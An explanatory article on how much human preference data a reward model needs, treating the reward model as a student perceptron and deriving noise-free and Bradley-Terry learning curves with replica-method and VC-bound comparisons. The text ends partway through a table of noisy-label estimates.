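# How much preference data fixes a reward model's decision boundary: what perceptron learning curves predict

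## How is a reward model like one perceptron learning from another?

A reward model is a neural network that gives a numerical score to text, usually a language model's response to a prompt. Developers train it on human judgments so that it gives higher scores to the responses people prefer, and then use it to train the language model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Every response the language model produces during training needs a score, and there are far more responses than people could read, so the reward model scores them instead.

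Human judgments take time and money to collect, so it helps to know how many a reward model needs before its rankings settle. Nobody can calculate this exactly for a modern network, but around 1990 physicists did so for a much simpler learner, the perceptron. Under some strong assumptions, a reward model is a perceptron.

### What a comparison contains

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described the version of RLHF that most later work has followed. The OpenAI team hired 40 contractors, who first wrote example responses for the language model to imitate. The contractors then ranked the language model's responses to about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on these rankings. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its responses scored higher with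 the reward model. A language model whose responses the reward model selects or shapes is called the policy.

Each data point is a comparison, made up of a prompt, two responses and a label for the one a person preferred. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on chatbots. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One response is just "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that this was true at the model's last update, and suggests checking a recent source. The person preferred the second response.

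That label carries one bit of information and doesn't include the person's reason. The person may have cared about the correct name, the caution or the extra length, and a scoring rule based on any of the three would fit. Telling these rules apart requires other comparisons, in which a short correct response is paired with a long wrong one. Each comparison rules out some scoring rules, and those that remain specify the wanted behaviour.

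People find it much easier to say which of two things they prefer than to give calibrated scores, even though scores would be more direct, as Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) note in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* Liu and colleagues similarly note that comparing responses is easier than writing a perfect one from scratch. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the preferences in their data came from a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, and did not represent human values in general.

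### The Bradley-Terry formula

People disagree with each other and sometimes with themselves, so the usual description of a comparison is a probability. In the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that a judge prefers response y₁ to response y₂, given the prompt x, depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. Judges split evenly between two responses with equal rewards. If the rewards differ by 1, the response with the higher reward has a 73% chance of winning, and if they differ by 3, it has a 95% chance. According to the survey *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026), the formula goes back to Zermelo, who used it for playing strengths in 1929, and Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952. *The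 Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) reports that it still dominates reward modelling. *Open Rubric System* (2026) proposes an alternative but also treats a single Bradley-Terry-style score as the standard interface.

The formula is a testable assumption about people. Under it, if judges prefer A to B by odds of 3 to 1 and B to C by 2 to 1, they must prefer A to C by 6 to 1. More generally, Pukdee and colleagues prove that the formula can represent a set of preferences if and only if each response can be assigned a positive number so that the odds for every pair are the ratio of their two numbers. The formula therefore can't represent preferences that run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors.

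Developers train the network by minimising the loss −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the comparisons. Lambert derives this loss by maximum likelihood in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A pair that the network ranks correctly by a margin of 2 contributes 0.13 to the loss, and a pair it ranks wrongly by the same margin contributes 2.13, so the pairs it gets wrong change the network most.

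One can also multiply the reward difference by a factor β, the inverse temperature. At β = 0, every label is a coin flip. As β grows, the S-curve steepens, and in the limit it becomes a step, so the response with the higher reward always wins. The perceptron picture is simplest in this noise-free limit.

### From a reward to the sign of a weighted sum

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model by replacing its output layer, which predicts the next word, with a "head" that produces a single number. The rest of the network turns the prompt and response into a list of numbers, the feature vector φ(x, y). This list has 768 entries for the small GPT-2, 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3, according to a table from Liu and colleagues. The head multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so the reward is r = w·φ.

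Now take two responses to the same prompt, with feature vectors φ₁ and φ₂. The difference in reward is

w·φ₁ − w·φ₂ = w·(φ₁ − φ₂) = w·z,

where z stands for the feature difference φ₁ − φ₂. The network ranks the first response higher when w·z is positive and the second when it is negative. A perceptron is a single-layer network that outputs the sign of a weighted sum of its inputs. So the ranking of a pair is the output of a perceptron whose input is z. With the Bradley-Terry noise put back in, fitting w becomes logistic regression on feature differences, a standard statistical method.

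Suppose a reward model scores responses on two features, accuracy and length. Response A scores 1 on accuracy and 0 on length, while B scores 0 and 2, so z = (1, −2). If a judge prefers A, that label implies that the weight on accuracy is more than twice the weight on length. It rules out every weight vector that breaks this inequality, which confines w to one side of a plane through the origin. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) sets up learning from a noise-free teacher in this way.

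The decision boundary is the set of pairs with w·z = 0, where the reward model gives both responses the same score. Horner and Kühn (1996), in *Neural Networks*, describe the boundary of any perceptron as a flat surface at right angles to its weight vector. Perceptrons in general also have a threshold, which can shift that surface away from the origin. A reward model needs no threshold because swapping the two responses turns z into −z and must flip the label, so the boundary has to pass through the origin.

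### What comparisons cannot fix

Subtracting one response's features from the other's loses information. If a feature depends only on the prompt, such as its topic, both responses share it, so its entry in z is always zero and no number of comparisons can determine its weight. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) states the general result that two reward functions produce identical preference probabilities if they differ only by a function of the prompt. So a score of 5 on one prompt and 2 on another doesn't mean that the first response is better, or even that it is good.

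This loss is mostly harmless for policy training, since the same paper also shows that two such reward functions lead to the same best policy. But it does affect how we count dimensions. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analyses linear rewards learned from differences within a prompt. Its error bound contains the number of directions that such differences can identify, which may be smaller than the number of features.

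Comparisons between responses to different prompts are an exception, because they would determine some of what otherwise cancels. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) observes that the formula does not require both responses to answer the same prompt. Without comparisons across prompts, much can remain undetermined. *ResponseRank* (2025) cautions that learned scores support meaningful comparisons only between items or features that similar training comparisons connect. If judges compared poems only with poems and recipes only with recipes, the data would give no basis for ranking a poem against a recipe.

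The decision boundary depends only on the direction of the weight vector w, not on its scale. Doubling every weight doubles every reward difference but doesn't change its sign, so the ranking stays the same. The scale does affect how confident the predicted probabilities are, and how much the reward counts relative to the penalty that keeps a policy close to its starting point.

### Teacher, student and the angle between them

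The theory needs a correct rule to compare the reward model with. The textbook *Statistical Mechanics of Learning*, by Engel and Van den Broeck, describes a teacher network that labels examples and a student network that receives only the examples and their labels. Here the teacher is a weight vector t that stands for the judges' true preferences, and the student is the reward model, with weights w. The judges have no such vector in their heads, but assuming one lets us ask how quickly a learner finds a rule when one exists.

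Two numbers describe the situation. The first is α, the number of training examples n divided by the number of input dimensions d. The Anthropic Helpful and Harmless dataset has about 170,000 comparisons, so a reward head trained on it with LLaMA 7B's 4,096 features would have an α of roughly 41. The second is the overlap R, the cosine of the angle θ between w and t. It is 0 for a student that has learned nothing and 1 when the two vectors point the same way.

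The overlap gives the boundary error, which is the share of new pairs that student and teacher rank differently. Both rankings depend on z only through w·z and t·z, so only the projection of z onto the plane containing w and t matters. In that plane, the teacher's boundary is the line through the origin perpendicular to t, and the student's is the line through the origin perpendicular to w. The angle between the boundaries is therefore θ, the angle between w and t. The two lines divide the plane into four wedges. Student and teacher disagree in the two small wedges, each of angle θ, and agree in the two large ones.

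If the feature differences have no favoured direction, the shadow is equally likely to fall at any angle around the circle. The chance that it lands in a wedge of disagreement is then 2θ out of 2π, and so

boundary error = θ/π = arccos(R)/π.

Ariosto (2024) gives the same argument in *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks*. *Generalization properties of the token perceptron* (2026) derives an error formula for a more complex network and, as a check, recovers the arccosine result in the simplest case.

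| Overlap R | Angle θ | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 50% |
| 0.5 | 60° | 33% |
| 0.9 | 26° | 14% |
| 0.99 | 8.1° | 4.5% |
| 0.999 | 2.6° | 1.4% |

At an overlap of R = 0.9, the student still misranks one pair in seven. Close to R = 1, the error is about √(2(1 − R))/π, so reducing the error tenfold requires shrinking 1 − R a hundredfold. When θ is small, the wedges where the student and teacher disagree lie close to the teacher's boundary, so the remaining errors fall on pairs that the teacher scores almost equally.

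What the formula leaves out is how R depends on α. That takes heavier machinery from statistical physics, the replica method among it.

### Ranking two binary numbers

Engel and Van den Broeck open their book with a perceptron small enough to inspect by hand. It has 20 inputs, each +1 or −1. The first ten encode one binary number and the last ten encode another. The output should be +1 if the first number is larger and −1 if it is smaller.

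Weights that do this perfectly are easy to write down: 512, 256, 128 and so on down to 1 for the first number, and the same values with minus signs for the second. The student doesn't get them. It starts from random weights and receives a random set of correctly labelled examples. Whenever it gets one wrong, the learning rule shifts the weights to make that mistake less likely, and this goes on until every training example comes out right. (Reward models get a gentler treatment. Developers usually run through the comparisons only once, to avoid overfitting.)

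There are 2²⁰ possible inputs, a little over a million. With no examples, the student is right half the time by chance. After a few hundred examples, it has seen only a few in every ten thousand inputs, but its error over all of them, averaged over 1,000 random training sets, is already small. The paper's explanation is that a perceptron can represent very few of the possible ways to label the inputs, so a modest number of examples is enough to pick out the right one.

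They also looked at the weights after 50 and after 200 examples. The weights on the three leading bits of each number had settled first, because those bits decide the ranking whenever they differ between the two numbers, which happens in 7/8 of all cases. In the remaining 1/8, a guess is right half the time, so a student with only these six weights correct already scores 15/16, or about 94%. The last bits decide the ranking only when the first nine bits of both numbers agree, which happens once in 512 inputs. A training set of 200 will often contain no such case, so the last part of the error goes away slowly.

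This task is a small version of reward modeling. Each number corresponds to a response, its ten bits are the features, and its value is the reward. The label shows only which response has the higher reward, not the rewards themselves. In the perfect solution, the second ten weights are the negatives of the first ten, so the perceptron computes w·φ₁ − w·φ₂. The textbook's student must learn this symmetry from the data, while a reward model has it built in because the same network scores both responses. That leaves ten free weights instead of 20, so 200 examples give α = 20 instead of 10.

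Like the perceptron, a reward model is slow to learn the last bits. If a quality of responses decides only one comparison in 500, the model will learn its weight late, when the average error is already low. This matters if the quality is, for example, whether a response gives dangerous instructions.

### What the mapping assumes

The step from a reward model to a student perceptron, and from there to the arccosine, rests on five assumptions.

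- The reward is a weighted sum of the features. If judges like a response that is either brief or well sourced but dislike one that is both, no weights on those two features will reproduce their ranking.
- The features stay fixed while the weights change. In practice developers commonly train the whole network, features included.
- The feature differences are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with the same spread in every direction. Real features overlap in what they measure, and when a labeler ranks several responses to one prompt, the resulting pairs share responses and are not independent.
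- A single teacher with fixed weights produced every label, without error. Real labels come from many people, and *Lecture 8*, from the course that accompanies Lambert's book, lists further trouble: preferences drift during labeling and depend on context and framing.
- New pairs come from the same distribution as the training pairs. Developers typically collect comparisons on responses from the language model as it was before reinforcement learning, and reinforcement learning then changes the responses.

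## How does the theory get an error rate from a number of examples?

Predicting the boundary error from the amount of data requires knowing the overlap R that a student typically reaches after α examples per dimension. Physicists worked this out by calculating how much of the space of possible students remains consistent with the data. They assumed the perceptron picture, with noise-free labels and feature differences that have no favoured direction.

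### What the labels leave over

Only the direction of a weight vector affects the ranking, so every possible student is a point on a sphere in d dimensions. A labelled comparison splits the sphere into two halves and rules out one of them. The version space is the set of students that agree with every label so far. Its volume, as a share of the whole sphere, is

V = ∫ dw ∏ᵢ Θ(yᵢ w·zᵢ),

where zᵢ is the feature difference in comparison i, yᵢ = ±1 is its label, and Θ(x) is 1 if x is positive and 0 otherwise. A single disagreement makes the product 0, so the integral counts only students that agree with all n labels.

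The volume starts at 1, and the first label halves it. Other early labels also remove about half of what remains. Later labels remove less, because most of the remaining students already rank a new pair the way the teacher does. On average, the share that the next label removes equals the boundary error of a student picked at random from the version space.

Labeled examples quickly rule out students with large errors. A student with boundary error ε agrees with the labels on all n random examples with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues start from this probability in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*. For 50 examples, it is 0.5% if the student's error is 10%, and 61% if the error is 1%.

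But poor students far outnumber good ones to begin with, because in many dimensions almost every direction is nearly at right angles to the teacher. The amount of space at angle θ is roughly proportional to (sin θ)ᵈ, so for d = 1,000 there is about 10⁶² times as much space around 90° as around 60°.

Multiplying the two effects gives the average volume of surviving students at angle θ:

(sin θ)ᵈ (1 − θ/π)ⁿ = exp{ d [ln sin θ + α ln(1 − θ/π)] }.

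Because d is large, nearly all of this volume lies at the angle that maximizes the square bracket. Haussler and colleagues describe such a bracket as a competition between entropy (how many students have a given error) and energy (how hard it is for them to fit the data). With few examples, entropy dominates and the angle stays near 90°. With many examples, the angle is small, and setting the bracket's derivative to zero gives θ ≈ π/α. Dividing by π gives a boundary error of about 1/α.

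Physicists call this shortcut the annealed approximation. *The Statistical Physics of Learning Revisited* (Biehl, 2021) uses it for very noisy training, the limit in which it becomes exact. *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby, 1992) compares it with the exact theory and finds it very good for rules that the student can represent, but not in general for other rules. In the noise-free case, the approximation correctly predicts that the error is proportional to 1/α, but overstates the error by 60%. The actual error of a random member of the version space is about 0.62/α.

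### Why the average volume misleads

The mistake is averaging V itself. Suppose each of ten labels is equally likely to leave 90% or 10% of the remaining volume. A label then leaves 50% on average, so the average final volume is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. But a typical run has five cuts of each size and ends at 0.9⁵ × 0.1⁵, or about 0.000006. The average is about 165 times larger because a few runs with mostly small cuts dominate it. After 100 labels, it is about 10²² times larger.

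Urbanczik (2002), in *Statistical Physics of Feedforward Neural Networks*, gives a starker example, in which coin flips decide the labels and there is no teacher. The average volume is then exactly 2⁻ⁿ. Yet once n exceeds 2d, almost every large training set leaves no student at all, and the whole average comes from the rare sets that do. (The same result is a warning about small datasets. With fewer than two comparisons per dimension, a perceptron can usually fit pure coin flips perfectly, so a perfect fit to the training labels is no evidence of a rule.)

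Averaging ln V solves this problem. Each label multiplies V by some fraction, so it adds a term to ln V, and a sum of many terms tends to stay close to its mean. Urbanczik's calculation gives a variance for (ln V)/d that shrinks as 1/d. Two developers who each collected their own random set of the same number of comparisons would therefore get nearly the same (ln V)/d and nearly the same boundary error.

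Averaging ln V is much harder. Averaging V was easy because the examples are independent, so we could average over them one at a time and multiply the results. But ln V is the logarithm of an integral over all students, and it doesn't split into a separate term for each example.

### Averaging copies

The replica method gets round this with an identity, which Zhong (2023), in *Non-Equilibrium Physics*, applies first to disordered magnets and then to perceptrons:

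ln V = limit of (Vᵐ − 1)/m as m goes to 0.

For V = 0.001, whose logarithm is −6.908, the right-hand side is −6.675 at m = 0.01 and −6.884 at m = 0.001. The average of ln V can therefore be found from the averages of Vᵐ at small m. These are no easier to compute directly than the average of ln V, but the averages of Vᵐ at m = 1, 2, 3 and so on are easier.

If one picks two students at random, the chance that both agree with all the labels is V². For m random students, called replicas, the chance is Vᵐ. To average Vᵐ over training sets, one needs only the probability that m given students all agree with the teacher on one random pair. Raising that probability to the power n gives the probability that they agree on all n examples.

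That probability depends on the m + 1 reward differences that the students and the teacher assign to the pair. Since the features are Gaussian, these differences are jointly Gaussian, and their correlations are the overlaps between the weight vectors. The d separate weights therefore affect this probability only through one overlap for each pair of students and one for each student with the teacher.

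Next, we count how many groups of m students have a given set of overlaps. Both this count and the probability of fitting the labels are exponential in d, so for large d a single set of overlaps dominates the integral. Replacing the integral by its dominant point is called the saddle-point method, and the square bracket in the annealed approximation came from the same idea.

Searching all possible sets of overlaps would still be difficult. The usual assumption, replica symmetry, is that no student is special, so that every two students have the same overlap q and every student has the same overlap R with the teacher. The formula then has just two unknowns, and m appears in it as an ordinary number that need not be whole. One can insert m = 0.01 or let m go to zero. (An oddity of the method is that the dominant point changes from a maximum over q to a minimum when m drops below 1. Urbanczik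 shows that the formula doesn't depend on q at m = 1, and the direction reverses there.)

One unknown disappears if the teacher is itself a random point on the sphere. Given the labels, any member of the version space is then equally likely to be the teacher. A random student's overlap with the teacher must equal its overlap with another random student, so R = q. With that, Urbanczik's formula reduces to

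average of (ln V)/d = ½[q + ln(1 − q)] + 2α ∫ Dx Φ(κx) ln Φ(κx), with κ = √(q/(1 − q)),

evaluated at the q where the right-hand side is stationary. Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and ∫ Dx means an average over a standard normal x. The first term is the entropy and the second comes from the labels. At q = 0, the formula gives −α ln 2, which is what n perfect halvings would produce.

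Mathematicians had good reason to distrust this, because knowing a function at whole numbers doesn't determine it near zero. Haussler and colleagues also objected that the method swaps the order of two limits without rigorous justification. Replica symmetry can fail as well, and Urbanczik notes that it does when no student fits all the labels.

### The fixed-point equations

Setting the derivative of the formula to zero gives equations that one can solve on a laptop. Aubin, Krzakala and colleagues (2020), in *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons*, write them down for the Bayes-optimal student, the best that any method can do on average. For each new pair, this student follows the majority of the version space. With the teacher's weights scaled to have variance 1, the equations are

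q = q̂ / (1 + q̂),

q̂ = α E[ 𝒵(y, √q ξ, 1 − q) · f(y, √q ξ, 1 − q)² ],

boundary error = arccos(√q) / π.

The symbols have these meanings:

- q is the overlap between two random members of the version space. It is 0 before any data and approaches 1 as the version space closes in on the teacher.
- q̂ is the amount of information that the examples supply about each weight.
- ξ is a standard normal number that stands for a random new pair. The members of the version space assign that pair reward differences with mean √q ξ and variance 1 − q.
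- y is the label, +1 or −1. E means a sum over both labels and an average over ξ.
- 𝒵(y, ω, v) is the probability of label y when the reward difference has mean ω and variance v. For noise-free labels it is Φ(yω/√v).
- f(y, ω, v) is the derivative of ln 𝒵 with respect to ω. It measures how far the label y shifts the estimate of ω, and it is large when the label is a surprise.

The second equation adds up the information in the labels to give q̂, and the first converts q̂ into q, which measures knowledge of the weights. If one observes a standard normal quantity through Gaussian noise of variance 1/q̂, the best estimate captures a share q̂/(1 + q̂) of its variance. Each equation takes the other's result as input, so one starts from a guess for q and computes q̂ and q in turn until both stop changing.

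The third equation contains √q rather than q because the Bayes-optimal student averages the weights over the version space. A random student from that space has overlap q with the teacher, so its error is arccos(q)/π. Averaging lowers the error by cancelling some of the students' mistakes. The averaged vector has length √q and scalar product q with the teacher, so the cosine of the angle between them is q/√q = √q. According to *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues, 2017), this single averaged perceptron is as good as the full majority vote.

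Solving the equations numerically gives the noise-free learning curve:

| Examples per dimension α | q | Error, Bayes-optimal student | Error, random member of the version space |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 25% | 33% |
| 1.6 | 0.65 | 20% | 27% |
| 4.1 | 0.90 | 10% | 14% |
| 8.7 | 0.976 | 5% | 7.1% |
| 44 | 0.999 | 1% | 1.4% |

For large α there is a short formula. As q approaches 1, the second equation becomes q̂ ≈ 0.7206 α/√(1 − q), while the first gives q̂ ≈ 1/(1 − q). Together they imply √(1 − q) ≈ 1/(0.7206 α). The error is about √(1 − q)/π, so

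Bayes-optimal boundary error ≈ 0.4417/α.

Reaching a 5% error therefore takes 0.4417/0.05 ≈ 8.8 examples per dimension, close to the 8.7 from the full equations. For a reward head on LLaMA 7B's 4,096 features, that is about 36,000 comparisons. The 170,000 comparisons in Anthropic's dataset would reduce the error to 1.1%.

These predictions depend on the theory's assumptions, one of which is that the features have no favoured direction. Biehl reassuringly calls this in a sense a worst case, because all the information about the rule is then in the labels, whereas real data often form clusters with a gap between them that hints at where the boundary runs.

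The error falls as 1/α because the average noise-free comparison becomes more informative as the student improves. A label is informative only if the pair lies so close to the boundary that the surviving students would label it differently. Such pairs become rarer as learning proceeds, in proportion to √(1 − q), but the information each one gives about the boundary's position grows faster, as 1/(1 − q). If every example carried the same amount of information, 1 − q would fall as 1/α and the error only as 1/√α.

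### How much the learning rule matters

Developers minimise a loss function instead of averaging over a version space, and the same theory covers this case. The table below compares several rules at large α and gives the number of examples per dimension that each formula implies.

| Learning rule | Boundary error at large α | α for 5% error | α for 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 0.4417/α | 9 | 44 |
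| Logistic loss, best regularisation | within about 0.00001 of Bayes-optimal | 9 | 44 |
| Maximum margin | 0.500/α | 10 | 50 |
| Random member of the version space (Gibbs learning) | 0.625/α | 12 | 62 |
| Ridge regression | 0.2405/√α | 23 | 580 |

When q is close to 1, the error of Gibbs learning is √2 times the optimal error, because arccos(q) is √2 times arccos(√q). Urbanczik reports that even the worst member of the version space has an error that falls as 1/α, with a larger constant. Any method that fits all the noise-free labels therefore achieves the 1/α rate.

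The maximum-margin student, whose boundary is as far as possible from the nearest training example, needs 13% more data than the Bayes-optimal student to reach the same error rate.

Ridge regression is the exception. It treats the labels +1 and −1 as if they were measurements of the reward difference itself, and fits them by least squares with a penalty on large weights. But a label gives only the sign of the difference, and even the best straight-line fit leaves 36% of the label's variance unexplained. This unexplained part acts as noise that does not shrink as examples are added, so the information per example stays fixed and the error falls only as 1/√α.

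Without the penalty, the error of least squares also rises before it falls at small α. The formulas of Aubin and colleagues give an error of 34% at α = 0.5, 50% at α = 1, and 21% at α = 2. At α = 1, where there are exactly as many examples as dimensions, the student does no better than chance because it needs enormous weights to fit every label exactly. A large enough penalty removes this peak, but no penalty improves the rate at large α.

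The logistic loss matters most for reward models because it is the Bradley-Terry loss that developers already minimise. Aubin and colleagues found that training with this loss and the right penalty on large weights gives an error so close to the optimum that they had to plot the difference separately. They also constructed a loss that reaches the optimum exactly, but it requires knowing the distribution of the teacher's weights and would reduce the error very little.

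The result depends on choosing the penalty well. The best penalty shrinks towards zero as the amount of data grows, and with a fixed penalty the error no longer falls at the same rate. As the penalty approaches zero, the logistic student becomes the maximum-margin student, so a developer who uses no regularisation loses at most a little accuracy. These results assume that the student has fully minimised its loss, which a reward model may not do in its single pass through the comparisons.

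### Proofs and a check at finite size

Barbier and colleagues proved the replica formula for the Bayes-optimal error. They gradually deformed the learning problem into a set of independent one-variable estimation problems, which are simple to solve, and tracked how the average logarithm changed. The proof covers a wide family of single-layer models. The inputs must be independent with mean zero and variance one, but they need not be Gaussian. The proof confirmed results that physicists had published decades earlier.

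Aubin and colleagues used a different tool, Gordon's inequalities, for students that minimise a loss. These inequalities relate a minimisation problem that contains a large random matrix to a simpler one that contains only random vectors. The simpler problem reduces to a few scalar equations, which they showed are equivalent to the replica equations. Their proof requires a convex loss, such as the logistic, hinge or square loss, with a squared penalty on the weights.

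Both proofs concern the limit of infinitely many dimensions. To test the theory at a realistic size, Aubin and colleagues trained ridge, hinge and logistic students with ordinary software at d = 1,000 and averaged 20 runs. The simulated errors fell on the theoretical curves, with error bars so small that they were left out. Language models have feature vectors of about this length or longer, so finite dimension is unlikely to make the theory fail for reward models, and the form of the data is a more serious concern.

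### Why general bounds promise less

Computer scientists relate error to data without assuming anything about the distribution of the inputs. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the largest number of points that a class of rules can label in every possible way, and for a perceptron it is about d. A standard theorem limits the gap between training error and true error to the order of √(d/n) = 1/√α. Rademacher complexity, a related measure of how well the class can fit random labels, gives the same rate here. Halving the error actually takes twice as much data, rather than the four times that this rate would imply.

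The discrepancy arises because these bounds are uniform, meaning they hold for every weight vector at once. Aubin and colleagues cite an earlier replica calculation that found a gap of order 1/√α for some weight vectors in this problem, so no uniform bound could have a better rate. But a sensible learning rule doesn't select those vectors.

Bounds based on the margin are worse, even though they use the fact that a perceptron can separate the data. The margin shrinks so fast as examples accumulate that the bound grows, to about 4√α at large α. At nine examples per dimension the bound is about 12, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

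VC theory can do better than 1/√α when the class contains the true rule, as it does for the noise-free perceptron. Haussler and colleagues point out that the bound in this case is d/n, or 1/α, up to logarithmic factors. The physicists' advantage is then mostly in the constant, and to get it they have to know the input distribution. The VC bounds hold for any distribution, and for every class of rules there is some distribution on which they are nearly tight.

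Nobody knows the distribution of feature differences for a reward model, which is a reason to use the general bounds. But these bounds are uninformative when n is smaller than d, and Haussler and colleagues mention experiments on handwritten digits in which networks generalised well with far fewer examples than weights. The replica curve is more useful to a developer who needs a number for planning, as long as they treat it as an estimate and not a guarantee.

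### When the error jumps to zero

So far the weights could take any value. Suppose instead that every weight of both the teacher and the student is either +1 or −1. Then the error drops suddenly to zero at a finite number of examples per dimension, rather than declining gradually.

The reason is that a binary student can't be arbitrarily close to the teacher without being identical to it. If d = 1,000, a student with one wrong weight has an overlap of 1 − 2/1,000 = 0.998 with the teacher, so by the arccosine formula it misranks 2% of pairs. Over 1,249 examples, it should contradict about 25 labels, and the chance that it contradicts none is about 10⁻¹¹. Only 1,000 such students exist, so almost certainly none of them agrees with every label. But with continuous weights, there are always students close enough to the teacher to agree with all the labels, and more data only shrinks the region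 they occupy.

Counting gives a lower and an upper limit on where the jump can occur. Each label supplies at most one bit and the teacher has d unknown bits, so perfect learning is impossible below α = 1. The upper limit comes from repeating the annealed calculation with the number of binary students at each overlap in place of (sin θ)ᵈ. The expected number of wrong survivors falls below one at α ≈ 1.45, and just before that point the typical survivor still has an error of 25%. The true threshold is lower, because the average number of survivors again exceeds the typical number. The replica method gives a threshold of α ≈ 1.249, and Barbier and colleagues proved the formula that yields this value.

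Finding the teacher efficiently can take more examples than are needed to determine it. Checking all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates is infeasible, so Barbier and colleagues studied an efficient algorithm called generalised approximate message passing. It repeatedly updates an estimate of each weight, and its progress follows the fixed-point equations step by step. Between α ≈ 1.249 and α ≈ 1.493, the equations for binary weights have a second solution with a substantial error, and the algorithm gets stuck there. It reaches the teacher only above 1.493. For d = 1,000, about 1,249 examples determine the teacher, but the algorithm needs about 1,493 to find it. Barbier and colleagues knew of no efficient method that succeeds between these thresholds and were inclined to think that none exists. This gap does not occur with continuous weights.

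In 1992, Seung and colleagues covered both kinds of curve in one general theory. They found that when the student can represent the rule, the number of examples needed should scale with the number of adjustable weights. In networks with continuous weights and smooth responses, the error falls as an inverse power of the number of examples, while networks without that smoothness can jump from poor to perfect performance.

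A reward model belongs with the smooth networks, because each of its weights can take thousands of values even at finite precision, and there is no reason to expect human preferences to consist of weights of equal size. Even if they did, a reward model trained the usual way would not show the jump. Aubin and colleagues found that a student trained with a squared penalty has the same learning curve whether the teacher's weights are Gaussian or binary. A learning rule can benefit from binary weights only if it is built to assume them.

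## How much do noisy human labels slow the learning?

With noise-free labels, the boundary error falls as 1/α. Human labels are noisy, and under the Bradley-Terry formula the error falls only as 1/√α. At β = 1, reaching a boundary error of 5% takes about 196 examples per dimension, instead of 9 without noise, and reaching 1% takes about 4,900 instead of 44.

### Three noise regimes

Suppose the teacher's weight vector t has length 1 and the feature differences z are Gaussian with variance 1 in every direction, so that t·z is standard normal. The teacher now prefers the first response with probability σ(β t·z). The reward difference is β t·z, so the inverse temperature β is its typical size.

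Hsu and Mazumdar (2024), in *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression*, asked how many examples it takes to bring the student's weight vector within a distance ε of the teacher's, when both have length 1. For small ε this distance is nearly the angle between the vectors in radians, so the boundary error is about ε/π. An error of 5% corresponds to ε ≈ 0.157, and 1% to ε ≈ 0.031. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, they found:

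| Inverse temperature | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| β below about 1 | d/(β²ε²) |
| β between about 1 and 1/ε | d/(βε²) |
| β above about 1/ε | d/ε |

The last row is the noise-free rate. The more accurate the boundary has to be, the larger β must be before this rate applies. Labels count as practically noise-free for a 5% error once β exceeds about 6, but for a 1% error β has to exceed about 32.

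### What a label near the boundary is worth

Suppose one candidate student gives a pair a reward difference of +0.05 and another gives it −0.05. A single noise-free label would eliminate one of them. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, however, the first student predicts that the first response wins 51.25% of the time, and the second predicts 48.75%. Telling them apart with 95% confidence takes about 4,300 labels of that pair.

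Pairs far from the boundary have more reliable labels, but those labels don't distinguish the two students either. If one student gives a reward difference of 3.0 and the other 3.1, they predict win rates of 95.3% and 95.7%.

With noisy labels, the error falls only as 1/√α, because the average example gives the same amount of information however good the student already is. The 1/α rate depended on examples becoming more precise as the student improved, and noise prevents this.

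Statisticians measure this amount as Fisher information, which describes how sharply the probabilities of the labels change when the weights change. For a change of direction away from the teacher, each example contributes on average

J = β² E[σ(βx)(1 − σ(βx))],

where x is a standard normal number. The formula accounts for the first two regimes. When β is small, nearly every label is close to a coin flip, the product in the brackets is close to 1/4, and J ≈ β²/4. When β is large, only pairs with |x| below about 1/β have uncertain labels. Their share shrinks as 1/β, and J ≈ 0.4β. The third regime begins when this band of uncertain pairs is narrower than the wedge in which student and teacher disagree. Most labels inside the wedge are then correct, so they work like noise-free ones.

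Hsu and Mazumdar's lower limits on the number of examples apply to every possible method, but their constants are loose. At β = 1, their limit is less than 1/200 of the number of examples that logistic regression needs, so it shows the shape of the curve but is too low to use for planning.

For β below 1, they point out that a very crude method already achieves the best rate. It multiplies each feature difference by its label, +1 or −1, and averages the results. Comparing its error with J shows that it needs 21% more examples than logistic regression at β = 1 and 91% more at β = 2.5, so a better algorithm gains little when labels are very noisy.

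### The calculation at β = 1

The constants below are calculated from the standard large-sample formula for logistic regression, not taken from a published result. They assume the same Gaussian features and a teacher with β = 1.

1. The share of labels that contradict the teacher's noise-free ranking is the average of σ(−|x|), which is about 32.5%.
2. The Fisher information J is about 0.207 per example.
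3. With n examples, the student's error in each direction at right angles to the teacher has variance 1/(0.207n). There are d − 1 such directions, so the squared angle between student and teacher is about d/(0.207n), or 1/(0.207α).
4. The angle is therefore about 2.20/√α, and dividing by π gives a boundary error of about 0.70/√α.

Setting this equal to 5% gives α ≈ 196, and setting it to 1% gives α ≈ 4,900. A reward head on LLaMA 7B's 4,096 features would need about 800,000 comparisons for a 5% error and 20 million for 1%.

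The same steps work for any β. They also give the probability that two annotators agree, which is 1 − 2J/β² if both follow the same teacher with independent noise.

| β | Labels that contradict the teacher | Two annotators agree | α for 5% error | α for 1% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40.4% | 53% | 690 | 17,200 |
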